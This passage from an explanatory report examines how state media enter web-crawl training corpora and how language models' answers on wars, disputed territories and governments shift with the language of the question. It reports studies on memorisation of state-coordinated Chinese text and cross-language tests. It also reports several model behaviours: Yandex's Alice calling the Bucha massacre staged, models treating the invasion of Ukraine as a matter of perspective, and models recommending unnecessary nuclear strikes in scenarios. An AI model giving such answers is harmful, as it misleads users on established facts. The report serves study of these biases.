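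These percentages use the 2025 labels throughout. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises, from 33% to 82%, but the endpoint is 11 points lower. The audit can also understate government control. Poland's Law and Justice government controlled the public broadcaster from 2016 until late 2023, yet the audit counts 95% of Polish outlets' non-English pages as independent and none as controlled. The audit also uses a current list of addresses, so it may miss older pages from outlets that have since changed address.

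The audit leaves out private newspapers and broadcasters, which dominate the news in many countries, so the 93% is not a share of all news either. Li and colleagues say that a count of all news pages would be a better denominator.

State media supply a much larger part of the text in some other languages:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media | Controlled, as a share of state media pages |
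|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high figure doesn't show which state's outlets publish in the language. China has published in Uyghur, and so has the United States, through Radio Free Asia. The 2025 labels class both countries' outlets as controlled, so a model's training text could include two opposite accounts of Xinjiang from these outlets. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria, but Nigerian state outlets contribute only 323 non-English pages to the collection. Most of the roughly 40,000 Hausa pages probably come from foreign broadcasters such as the BBC and Germany's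 Deutsche Welle, which both run Hausa services.

Belarus shows the opposite mismatch. Its state outlets account for 852,000 non-English pages, but all countries' state media together have only about 164,000 pages in Belarusian, so at least four fifths of the Belarusian state's pages must be in another language, presumably Russian. A model asked about Belarus in Russian may draw on more Belarusian state media than one asked in Belarusian.

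### Publishers who block crawlers

Li and colleagues attribute the second jump mainly to publishers that told crawlers to stay away. They infer this from the page counts rather than from robots.txt files. Independent pages fell several-fold, while controlled ones changed much less. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the BBC announced in October 2023 that it was blocking the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl, and many other news publishers took similar steps around then.

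Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined robots.txt files in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) and estimated that within a year, from 2023 to 2024, owners had fully closed off the sources of at least 5% of the text in C4. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28%.

State-controlled outlets have less reason than independent ones to keep crawlers out. A newspaper that sells subscriptions, or hopes to sell its archive to an AI company, loses potential income when a crawler copies its articles for free. A ministry-funded news agency doesn't need that income and wants its articles to be widely read. Waight and colleagues make this argument about state-owned media generally, and add that these outlets have escaped the financial pressures that pushed many independent ones towards paywalls.

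If news outlets block crawlers, a corpus could lose most of its independent reporting on a current border dispute without a visible drop in test scores, so a developer might not notice. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper which found that models trained only on pages whose owners allow crawling had almost the same general knowledge as models trained without that restriction. But general-knowledge tests seldom include questions about how to describe such a dispute.

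Blocking affects recent events the most, because Common Crawl's older archives remain available. About two fifths of the English state media pages in the whole collection still come from independent outlets. A model trained on all the crawls since 2013 can learn about the 2014 annexation of Crimea from BBC reports of the time, but those crawls would contain far fewer such reports on a war that began in 2025. Commercial developers may fill the gap with their own crawlers or by buying licences, as OpenAI has done with the *Financial Times* and other publishers, so the trend in open crawls can't show what the newest commercial models were trained on.

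### Two accounts of Crimea

Li and colleagues compared 246,984 Russian and 22,017 Ukrainian articles from controlled outlets. They used language models to break the articles into short factual statements and another program to group the statements by topic. In English, there were 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones, a ratio of 53 to 1. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained only Russian statements, because Russian outlets covered events around the world, including Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war, while Ukrainian outlets mostly covered Ukraine.

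The imbalance also exists for Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia seized in 2014. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the English statements on most Crimea topics. The Ukrainian share was highest, at 21%, for the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, which Russia has banned.

The wording also differs. One Russian statement says the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says Russia "annexed" it. In November 2018 Russian forces seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. In the Russian version the vessels "illegally traversed the Russian maritime border", while in the Ukrainian version Russian ships fired on them and captured 24 sailors. As in the two reports of the aircraft shot down near the border, each side gives the part of the event that puts the other at fault.

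These differences remained even though the researchers had told the extracting model to discard opinion and editorial comment. Filtering opinion pieces out of a corpus would not remove the differences either.

Coverage in the outlets' home languages was more even. Both sides contributed to 236 of 247 topics, and Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of the statements about the Mejlis. Some of that balance reflects which articles the researchers chose. They analysed 31,000 in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian, although the full collection has 6.22 million non-English pages from Russian outlets and only 335,000 from Ukrainian ones. They also compared only controlled outlets, which left out about three quarters of Ukraine's non-English state media pages because those come from outlets that the database labels independent.

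### State-coordinated text in a Chinese corpus

In the first study of the Nature paper, Waight and colleagues searched by wording instead of web address. They gathered about 423,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these texts with all 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from older Common Crawl data.

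The comparison uses every run of five consecutive words in a document. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the similarity score is

similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in document 1 × runs in document 2)

Suppose a scripted article has 400 runs, a web page has 900, and they share 120. The score is 120 ÷ √(400 × 900) = 0.2, the cut-off Waight and colleagues set for a match. So a page can match even if most of it is unrelated to the script. To check the cut-off, two research assistants read sample pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

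About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

The researchers note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents with a Chinese Wikipedia address. That comparison overstates how much more common the state text is, because it counts copies of scripted articles on any site but counts Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia itself. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

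Known government and news sites supplied 12% of the matches but only 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, and the researchers' list of such sites is probably incomplete. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the Beijing party committee, had only 4,059. The top ten also included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Many matched pages combined several unrelated items, and most shared only some passages with a script.

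This suggests two routes into the corpus. Some sites reprint government scripts because they have to, and others repeat official formulas that have become the normal way to write about politics in China. Waight and colleagues think the second route is more common. Because of the second route, a match doesn't prove that anyone in government wrote or even saw the page. However, their two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state coordinates. When they searched a sample of CulturaX for text from Xinhua and the main evening television news, they found higher match rates on every topic.

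A source's share of the text on a given topic matters more than its share of the whole corpus. Imagine a corpus of a million pages, of which 2,000 discuss a particular border dispute. A foreign ministry wrote 400 of those pages and no others in the corpus. It supplied 0.04% of the corpus but 20% of the pages about the dispute. A model's answer to a question about the border will draw mostly on those 2,000 pages, and the 998,000 pages about recipes, football and software will do little to dilute the ministry's version.

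The same reasoning applies to the 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages that come from state media. That share is too small to matter if state outlets write about the same things as everyone else. But if they concentrate on subjects that few others cover, such as the legal status of the Mejlis, they may supply a large part of the text on those subjects. Nobody can tell which is true from the overall share, and Li and colleagues didn't calculate state media's share of the English text on each topic.

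### Testing models whose corpora are secret

For commercial models, Waight and colleagues could only look for traces of the training text in the output. Language models memorise a small part of their training text, especially passages that occur many times, and will sometimes complete such a passage from its opening words. In their second study, the researchers used a statistical method to select 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from the rest of CulturaX. They selected another 1,000 typical of ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

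The researchers treated a continuation as memorised if it was close enough to the real ending. They counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into that ending, then divided by the length of the longer text. The result had to be below 0.4, which allows up to seven changes for a 20-character ending.

Waight and colleagues tested three OpenAI and two Anthropic models from 2023 and 2024 and found that they had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones. The ordinary phrases were a demanding comparison because they included legal disclaimers that appear on many Chinese websites. The state phrases were also harder to predict by a standard measure of uncertainty, so easy wording doesn't explain the result. The researchers have since repeated the test with newer models on the paper's companion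 website.

The threshold is loose enough to count some doubtful cases as memorised. In one, the original phrase recommended China's path to countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence, but the model ended it with countries that want to keep their distinctive culture. Other completions were exact, including a string of party slogans about the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds".

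A correct ending is good evidence that the wording was in the training text, but it doesn't identify the source page. Official slogans appear all over the Chinese web, so a model could learn them without being trained on any scripted articles. Waight and colleagues therefore also tested three-sentence passages, chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is harder to explain by slogans alone. But the test can't show how much of this text a model was trained on, or whether the text affected the stances in its answers. A model might complete a slogan from its first half and still describe the party critically when asked about it.

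A failure to complete a phrase is even weaker evidence of what a model was trained on. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce only about 1% of its training data. Some models also declined to answer, on average for 63 of the state-coordinated phrases and 40 of the ordinary ones, and the researchers excluded those cases. A model may therefore have been trained on a great deal of state-coordinated text that this method can't detect.

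## Do answers about wars and territory change with the language of the question?

Language models' answers about wars and territory often change with the language of the question, but by very different amounts, and not always towards the side whose language the user chose. Researchers have tested this with questions about air strikes, borders, historical quarrels and an invented naval crisis. We should expect some difference if a model's answers depend on the text it learned from and each side in a conflict writes mostly in its own language.

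### Death tolls in two languages

Steinert and Kazenwadel ran the first careful test of this kind, on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. They randomly picked 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds from a research database of violent events. They asked the model for the death toll of each strike 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the attacked group.

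On average, the tolls were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (plus or minus 11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (plus or minus 12). The percentage for each strike is

gap = (toll in the targeted group's language − toll in the attacker's language) ÷ average of the two tolls

If the answer is 10 deaths in Arabic and 7 in Hebrew, the gap is 35% (the difference of 3 divided by the average of 8.5), although the Hebrew figure is 30% below the Arabic one.

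The reported toll was lower in the attacker's language in both conflicts, Hebrew in one and Turkish in the other. Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic, while Turkish has far more than Kurdish, so the amount of text in a language can't explain the direction of the gap.

Some answers denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 such answers in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. In Turkish, the model often described 13 Turkish citizens whom the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, had killed in a cave in 2021. Counting all such answers as death tolls of zero raises the average gap above 50%. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in each Israeli strike, the answers mentioned child deaths six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and used "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as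 in Arabic.

When asked in Arabic, GPT-3.5 probably overstated the tolls because it confused the strikes with deadlier ones, not because it repeated inflated figures from Arabic newspapers. The researchers looked up Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, and the tolls in them matched those in the database, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5's Arabic tolls were well above both. The confusion can still depend on the language, because different events dominate Arabic and Hebrew news.

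Media slant is therefore only part of the cause, and it seems to work mainly by omission. For the 50 Turkish strikes, the researchers found only one Turkish report that gave a toll, and it mentioned one death where the database has five. They could not compare the two sides' newspapers in either conflict because the news archive had nothing in Hebrew or Kurdish. A model that retains more information about minor events should make fewer of these mistakes. On ten strikes from each conflict, GPT-4 gave fewer exact tolls and fewer denials than GPT-3.5, but its tolls still differed between languages in the same direction.

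### One war in 112 languages

In a much larger test from September 2026, Chupilkin put ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine to three current models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model responded to every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 answers in total. Negative scores favour Ukraine.

The pooled answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language. The scores ran from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Swedish scored −53.87, Russian −44.97 and Mandarin Chinese −42.72.

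The scores for Russian and Ukrainian are about 25 points apart, mostly because the Ukrainian score is far from the average. The mean of the country scores, which Chupilkin derives from official languages, was −47.92. Russian is only 3 points from that mean, while Ukrainian is almost 23. A user who asks in Russian gets a fairly typical answer by world standards, and one slightly more favourable to Ukraine than the answer in Mandarin.

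Chupilkin then compared the country scores with three measures of how countries view or treat the two sides:

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation (*r*) | Shared variation (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 | 32% |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes, 2022–2023 | 183 | 0.384 | 15% |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP, 2022–2026 | 41 | −0.707 | 50% |

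A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. For the UN votes, a vote for a resolution counted as 0, an abstention as 0.5 and a vote against as 1. The correlations show that all three models tended to give answers less favourable to Ukraine in the languages of countries that view Russia more favourably, vote with Ukraine less and give it less aid. The pattern held when Chupilkin dropped any one pair of statements or left out every country that uses English, French or Spanish.

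The correlations are less precise than they look. Chupilkin gives a range of 0.441 to 0.623 for the correlation with public opinion, which accounts for the choice of topics and the randomness of the answers but not for the choice of countries. If the 35 countries were a random sample, the standard formula would give a range of about 0.29 to 0.76.

These correlations also don't show where the differences come from. Chupilkin suggests that propaganda aimed at foreign audiences may have entered the training text, but didn't examine a corpus and says the study doesn't trace any narrative through one. Ordinary journalism could produce the same correlations if newspapers mostly write what their readers already believe. Post-training could too, if the people who rate a model's answers in Polish see the war differently from those who rate them in Hindi.

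Mapping languages to countries adds another problem. The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning country score, at −38.25, and Chupilkin notes reports that Russian military personnel have supported its armed forces. But its official languages are French and Sango. If its score is the average of the two, French must score about −49, close to the world mean, and Sango alone accounts for the country's top ranking.

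Very little text exists in Sango, so poor comprehension or a poor translation may have pulled its score towards zero. Mali, the Maldives and Laos are also near that end of the list, and their main languages have little text online too.

The correlation with aid is the most persuasive of the three. Most of the 41 donors are rich countries whose languages have plenty of text, so poor comprehension is a weaker explanation for it. But the correlation may come largely from Russia's neighbours. After Ukraine, the countries with the most pro-Ukrainian scores are Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland, which all fear Russia, give generously, and have languages that few people use elsewhere.

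### Who owns a disputed territory?

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, turned Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes into a set of questions called BorderLines. It covers 251 territories and 49 languages. Every question has the same form, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?", and the model answers it in English and in the language of each claimant. Wikipedia names a single controlling country for 161 of the territories. The answers yield three scores:

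- recall, which is how often the model names the controlling country when asked in English
- bias, which is (*C* − *N*) ÷ *N*, where *C* is how often the model names the controlling country in that country's language and *N* is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages
- consistency, which is how often answers in two different languages agree

Ceuta is a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco claims. In the paper's example, a model answers "Spain" in English and Spanish but "Morocco" in Arabic. Its recall is 100%. *C*, the share of answers in the controlling country's language that name that country, is also 100%. *N*, the share of answers in the other claimants' languages that name the controlling country, is 0%. Consistency is 0 because the Spanish and Arabic answers differ. The bias formula divides by *N*, so it doesn't work for Ceuta alone and needs averages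 over many territories. For GPT-4, *C* was 76.9% and *N* was 63.2%, which gives a bias of about 22%.

This score reflects both bias and mistakes. When a question has only two options, every error in Arabic counts as an answer for Morocco, so a model that read Arabic worse than Spanish would look biased. Consistency can be calculated without deciding who controls the territory, so it is useful for the 90 hardest cases, where GPT-4's answers in different languages agreed 65.6% of the time, compared with 43.5% for random guesses.

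Li and colleagues also looked closely at three disputes. They gave GPT-4 a plain instruction to choose the most likely country, and in other prompts told it to begin its answer "As a UN peacekeeper" or as a citizen of the claimant country.

| Territory and query languages | Plain instruction | As a UN peacekeeper | As a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, in Russian / Ukrainian | Russia / Ukraine | Ukraine / Ukraine | Russia / Ukraine |
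| Taiwan, in simplified / traditional Chinese characters | Taiwan / Taiwan | China / Taiwan | China / Taiwan |
| Golan Heights, in Hebrew / Arabic | Israel / Israel | Israel / Syria | Israel / Syria |

Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones, so the second row compares two ways of writing Chinese rather than two languages. Under the plain instruction, only the answer about Crimea changed. The peacekeeper instruction cut the overall bias score from about 22% to 10%, but it also made the answers differ on Taiwan and the Golan Heights, where they had agreed under the plain instruction.

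GPT-4's full answers on Crimea differ less between languages than its choice of country does. In Russian, it chose Russia but noted that other countries recognise the peninsula as Ukrainian. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that Russia's annexation was illegal. Part of the problem is that "a territory of" can refer to who governs a place or who has the right to it. Russia governs Crimea, and most states consider it Ukrainian, so a model could be reporting the same two facts in both languages and changing only their order.

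Newer models seem more consistent across languages on Crimea. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* asked models "Who owns Crimea?" in Russian and Ukrainian, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose Ukraine each time. Answers on other disputes changed more. When seven models were asked about seven disputes in the languages of both sides, they reversed their position between the two languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). For instance, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

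Some of those reversals may have little to do with language. On Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, eight of the study's nine models gave the opposite answer to at least one of three English versions of the same question. A reversal between Hindi and Urdu would therefore not be surprising even if newspapers in the two languages covered the dispute identically. The Aegean result is stronger evidence that language matters, because GPT-4o-mini chose Greece in all three English versions.

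On two questions in the same study, no prompting method changed any model's majority answer across the different wordings. Every model answered that the Palestinians are oppressed and that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified, although two models gave the opposite answer on Qatar to at least one English wording. The Qatar result is weak evidence about national slant, because Qatar and the four countries that blockaded it all use Arabic. The result on the Palestinians is a real null result on a bitterly contested subject.

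### Rival histories and an invented sea

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found that the language of the question had little effect on models' answers about historical disputes. They collected 109 events, from the Opium Wars to recent trade sanctions, in which two of four powers (the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union) opposed each other. For each event they wrote a neutral description and each side's view. For the Greek civil war, for example, the Soviet view is that Western powers interfered with a popular movement, and the American view is that the United States helped to defend Greek democracy. The model could choose either view, call both correct or call both misleading.

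GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the American view when asked in English. Translating the questions into Russian, French or Chinese changed the four models' answers only slightly overall, and Salnikov and colleagues concluded that the models' positions were stable across languages. A notable exception was GPT-4o-mini's answers about events between the United States and China, where it chose the American view 78.6% of the time in English but 57.1% in Chinese.

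The category contains only 14 events, so that drop is from 11 events to 8. Two of the other models moved the opposite way. Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the American view for 28.6% of these events when asked in English and 50% when asked in Chinese. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot had a far larger effect than asking in Chinese. In English, this instruction raised their choice of the Chinese view to more than 90%.

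One likely reason for the small effect is that the question contained both sides' accounts, so the models had less need to draw on what they had learned from Chinese or American sources. But answers can differ by language even when the model is given a text to work from. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave a model equivalent instructions in Russian and Ukrainian to write a political analysis of the same Ukrainian civil society document. The Russian analysis described the activists as an illegitimate elite undermining the voters' mandate, much as Russian state media do, while the Ukrainian analysis described them as legitimate participants in a democratic debate.

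Smirnov's study uses one document, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The response format may matter more than the sample size. Salnikov and colleagues' models picked from four given positions, while Smirnov's had to generate its own wording, and political vocabulary is a large part of how Russian and Ukrainian writing about civil society differs.

Newspapers haven't reported on an invented conflict, so testing models on one can separate a language's general habits from its coverage of a particular event. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play out a crisis in the fictional Cerulean Sea, based on the disputes between Greece and Turkey. Each model spoke for one country or institution, in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Another model then rated how threatening each model's statements were, from 0 to 1.

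Llama 4, playing the country modelled on Greece, was more threatening in Turkish (0.765) than in English (0.645). Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the American role, was much less threatening in Turkish (0.185) than in English (0.480), and DeepSeek-R1 was also less threatening in Turkish. GPT-4o, playing the country modelled on Turkey, hardly changed. The average effect across the four Western models was indistinguishable from zero.

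Testing only Llama or only Gemini would have led to opposite conclusions about how Turkish affects a model. But each model played the same role in every game, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its role. With ten games per language, it could also reliably detect only large effects, so GPT-4o's result is inconclusive rather than evidence that language made no difference.

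Touchent found a large effect in Japanese, a language that belonged to neither side. In short scenarios, models advised a nuclear-armed nation on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. When a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one 40% of the time in other conditions but never in Japanese. In contested scenarios, the rate fell from 93% in other conditions to 17% in Japanese, perhaps because so much Japanese writing about nuclear weapons concerns Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whatever the cause, a language can evidently change how readily a model recommends violence without making it favour a particular country.

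### Gaza and Iran

Audits of chatbots during current wars are closer to what users experience, but they make causes harder to identify. In *The Bias in the Machine*, Ram asked three chatbots about the Israel–Gaza conflict in Hebrew from Israel, in Arabic from Lebanon and Israel, and in English from Britain. The answers gave different facts, held different parties responsible and used different sources. The chatbots also relied heavily on official state institutions, even when these were spreading disputed or misleading claims. Because language and location mostly changed together, some of the differences may come from services adapting to the user's country.

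In March 2026, *Lost in Translation*, a study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), compared English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran that February. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, wrote questions that a user who had encountered conspiracy theories might ask. The study reports 800 answers, but putting its eight questions ten times to four chatbots in two languages would make 640.

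Asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini said in one English answer that the government does so systematically, through state policy, media and education. A Persian answer said only that many observers think the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes is "sometimes blurred" in Iran's official media. The Persian answer is more favorable to the Iranian government, as one would expect if the model had learned from Iranian state media. ADL also offers the less political explanation that English has far more writing that identifies and explains antisemitism.

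Other differences seem to come from missing information. Some of Gemini's Persian answers discussed American involvement in a war with Iran as a future possibility, while its English answers mentioned the war and its American casualties. ChatGPT's English answers contained almost 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. It may have searched the web for the English questions and answered the Persian ones from its training data alone. If so, Persian speakers would have received outdated answers. That is a serious fault during a war, but it isn't evidence of bias toward Iran.

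### A change in strength or a change of side

The headline "the answer depends on the language" could describe many of these results, but it covers two kinds of change. A model may support the same side more firmly in one language than in the other (a change in strength), or it may support a different side in each language (a change of side).

Suppose country A shoots down an aircraft near its border with B, and models' support for A is scored from −100 to 100, with negative scores favoring B. One model scores 40 in A's language and 15 in B's. Another scores 10 in A's language and −15 in B's. The language shifts both scores by 25 points, but only the second model changes sides. A test that makes each model choose between A and B would record no effect for the first and a complete reversal for the second. The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of how much language matters, because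 it depends on how close each model's score was to zero.

The language of the question seems most likely to decide which side a model takes when the rest of the training text doesn't clearly favor one. On Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, none of the seven models that *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested in Russian and Ukrainian changed sides. Chupilkin's models didn't either, although their answers in those languages were 25 points apart. Some models did change sides on the Aegean dispute, on which far fewer governments and newspapers outside the region have taken a firm position.

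When the language of a question changes which side a model favors, the answer can still include the other side's claim. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined 75,896 answers from eleven models about achievements for which several nations claim credit. The query language affected which claim the model put forward, but 60.5% of the answers presented the credit as fully contested, 34.9% named a main claimant alongside at least one rival, and only 4.6% left out every rival.

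Weaker support for a position can still mislead when the facts are clear. The European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* audited answers about the war in Ukraine and found that 5% to 19% of them treated established facts as a matter of perspective. One model's answer was that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". That answer would score near the middle of an agreement scale and look moderate, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine is not in doubt.

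Alice, the assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, changes sides depending on the language of the question. Samokhodskyi, who audits what AI systems say about the war in Ukraine, reports that when asked in Russian, Alice blames Ukraine and the West for starting the war and calls the Bucha massacre staged. When Chupilkin questioned GPT, Claude and Gemini in Russian, their pooled answers still leaned clearly towards Ukraine, so the Russian language alone can't account for Alice's answers.

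Models can also lean in different directions in the same language. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, gave several models neutral English statements about events in the war and measured whether their output was closer in meaning to Russian or to Ukrainian news and Telegram posts. Each model had its own leaning, which persisted when the researchers changed the prompt, and standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect it.

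## Do answers about governments follow press freedom?

When a country's press is less free, language models tend to describe its government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. Waight and colleagues found this for China and then across 37 other countries. Their checks rule out several other explanations but not all, partly because countries with a free press also tend to be rich and in the same part of the world.

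Questions about a government's record, such as whether Turkmenistan's courts are fair, differ from questions about a war because there is no opposing side whose newspapers tell the story differently. Most of the Turkmen text that a model learns from probably comes from Turkmenistan, where the government controls what newspapers print.

### China's government in Chinese and English

In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries to GPT-3.5, each in Chinese and in English. The questions about China included whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress, China's parliament, is a "rubber stamp". Nine research assistants compared the answers blind. They picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on the others, which is about the same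 as guessing.

The 52.8% is an average of very different results. The control questions covered Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un as well as Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The assistants' choices seem to form two clusters, one where they mostly chose the Chinese-prompted answer and one where they mostly chose the English-prompted answer. Asking in Chinese therefore changed how favorable GPT-3.5's answers were on subjects other than China, but in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average.

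The researchers then used a model judge to compare pairs of answers from each of four models on a larger set of questions. The judge rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs from Claude Sonnet and 88.2% from the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

The effect was larger in the larger models, which suggests that poor comprehension of Chinese does not explain it. If the models gave vaguer answers in Chinese only because they understood it badly, a better model should narrow the gap. However, two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general rule, and GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than size.

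One of the paper's reviewers objected that the findings were unsurprising because models are known to reflect their training text. Waight and colleagues replied that a model uses many of the same internal components for every language, and that post-training changes the whole model. Either could have erased a difference between languages, so researchers needed to test whether one remained.

The fifth study used questions that real people had written, because few people ask a chatbot whether a parliament provides checks and balances. It used 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mention Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Again, every model tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

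The researchers also read a sample of WildChat and found 98 conversations in which users brought up Chinese politics. In 46 of them, the user asked the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and in 29 the user wanted information or an opinion. A slant in the model's answers could therefore reach teachers and colleagues who never used the chatbot.

WildChat's users aren't typical, since they shared their conversations in return for free access. Some of their requests also use official vocabulary, such as one about the significance of using "Chinese-style modernization" to advance the nation's "great rejuvenation". Those are party phrases, and in Chinese they probably lead a model towards party documents more strongly than their English translations do. The effect on users is real, but it may come from the wording of the request as much as from the language.

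### Other authoritarian governments in Chinese

Asking in Chinese also made answers about Russia and North Korea more favorable. The judge preferred the Chinese-prompted answer 53.5% to 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. It had no clear preference between answers about Britain or the United States. Waight and colleagues note that Chinese state media defend other authoritarian governments as well as their own. Chinese text might also be milder about rulers in general.

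Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, tested eight models in English and Mandarin on the leaders of 197 countries, which helps to separate these two explanations. They adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy. The model answered on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score:

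score = (answer − 2.5) ÷ 1.5

A leader who gets the lowest answer every time scores −1, and one who gets the highest every time scores +1. The researchers classified each leader as democratic or authoritarian from a standard dataset of political regimes. Averaging their results over the eight models gives these scores:

| Leaders | English | Mandarin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | −0.07 | 0.10 | +0.17 |
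| Democratic | 0.11 | 0.21 | +0.10 |

In Mandarin, the models rated both authoritarian and democratic leaders more highly. Ratings of democratic leaders rose about three fifths as much as ratings of authoritarian leaders, so much of the increase seems to come from the models being milder in Mandarin generally. The rest was specific to authoritarian leaders, and it narrowed the gap between the two groups in six of the eight models. The gap grew slightly in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta. Claude and Grok often failed to give a usable answer, but leaving them out hardly changes the averages.

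Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that psychologists published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes. All eight models agreed with the statements more in Mandarin than in English, although the difference was statistically significant for only four of them. Llama 4 Maverick rated "An insult to our honor should always be punished" an average of 1.33 out of 6 in English and 3.00 in Mandarin. That statement mentions no government, so favourable coverage of particular leaders can't fully explain the difference.

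In a third test, the researchers asked the models to name role models from 222 nationalities. Authoritarian figures, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad, made up about 14% of all the names in English and 19% in Mandarin. Some of this is unavoidable, because a country that has never had a democratic government has few democratic politicians to name. The models may also have treated "role model" as meaning "famous person". When the researchers specified that a role model should be good for society, the share of authoritarian figures fell but didn't disappear.

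The study can't show whether answers follow press freedom, because it covers only two languages. A difference between the English and Mandarin answers could come from anything that distinguishes the two bodies of text.

### Thirty-seven countries

For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues needed languages whose text comes mainly from one country. Suppose someone asks a model about Cuba's courts in Spanish. Cubans are only about 2% of the world's Spanish speakers, so the model may have learned about those courts mostly from newspapers in Madrid, Mexico City and Miami. A critical answer would show only that other countries' Spanish text outweighs Cuba's, not that Cuba's control of its own press has no effect on models.

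The rule that 70% of a language's speakers must live in the country reduces this problem. The researchers also required that a standard language detector recognise the language, and that GPT-4o be able to translate a sample of questions into it and back without losing too much meaning.

The rule excludes English, Arabic, Spanish and French, which leaves out most of the Americas, the Arab world and much of Africa. Russia and Iran aren't among the 37 countries either. The results therefore don't cover several of the governments whose media reach the most people abroad.

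A country can also have 70% of a language's speakers while much of its press uses other languages. Afrikaans represents South Africa in the study, although most South Africans speak another language at home. Hindi represents India, which has large newspapers in English and many other languages.

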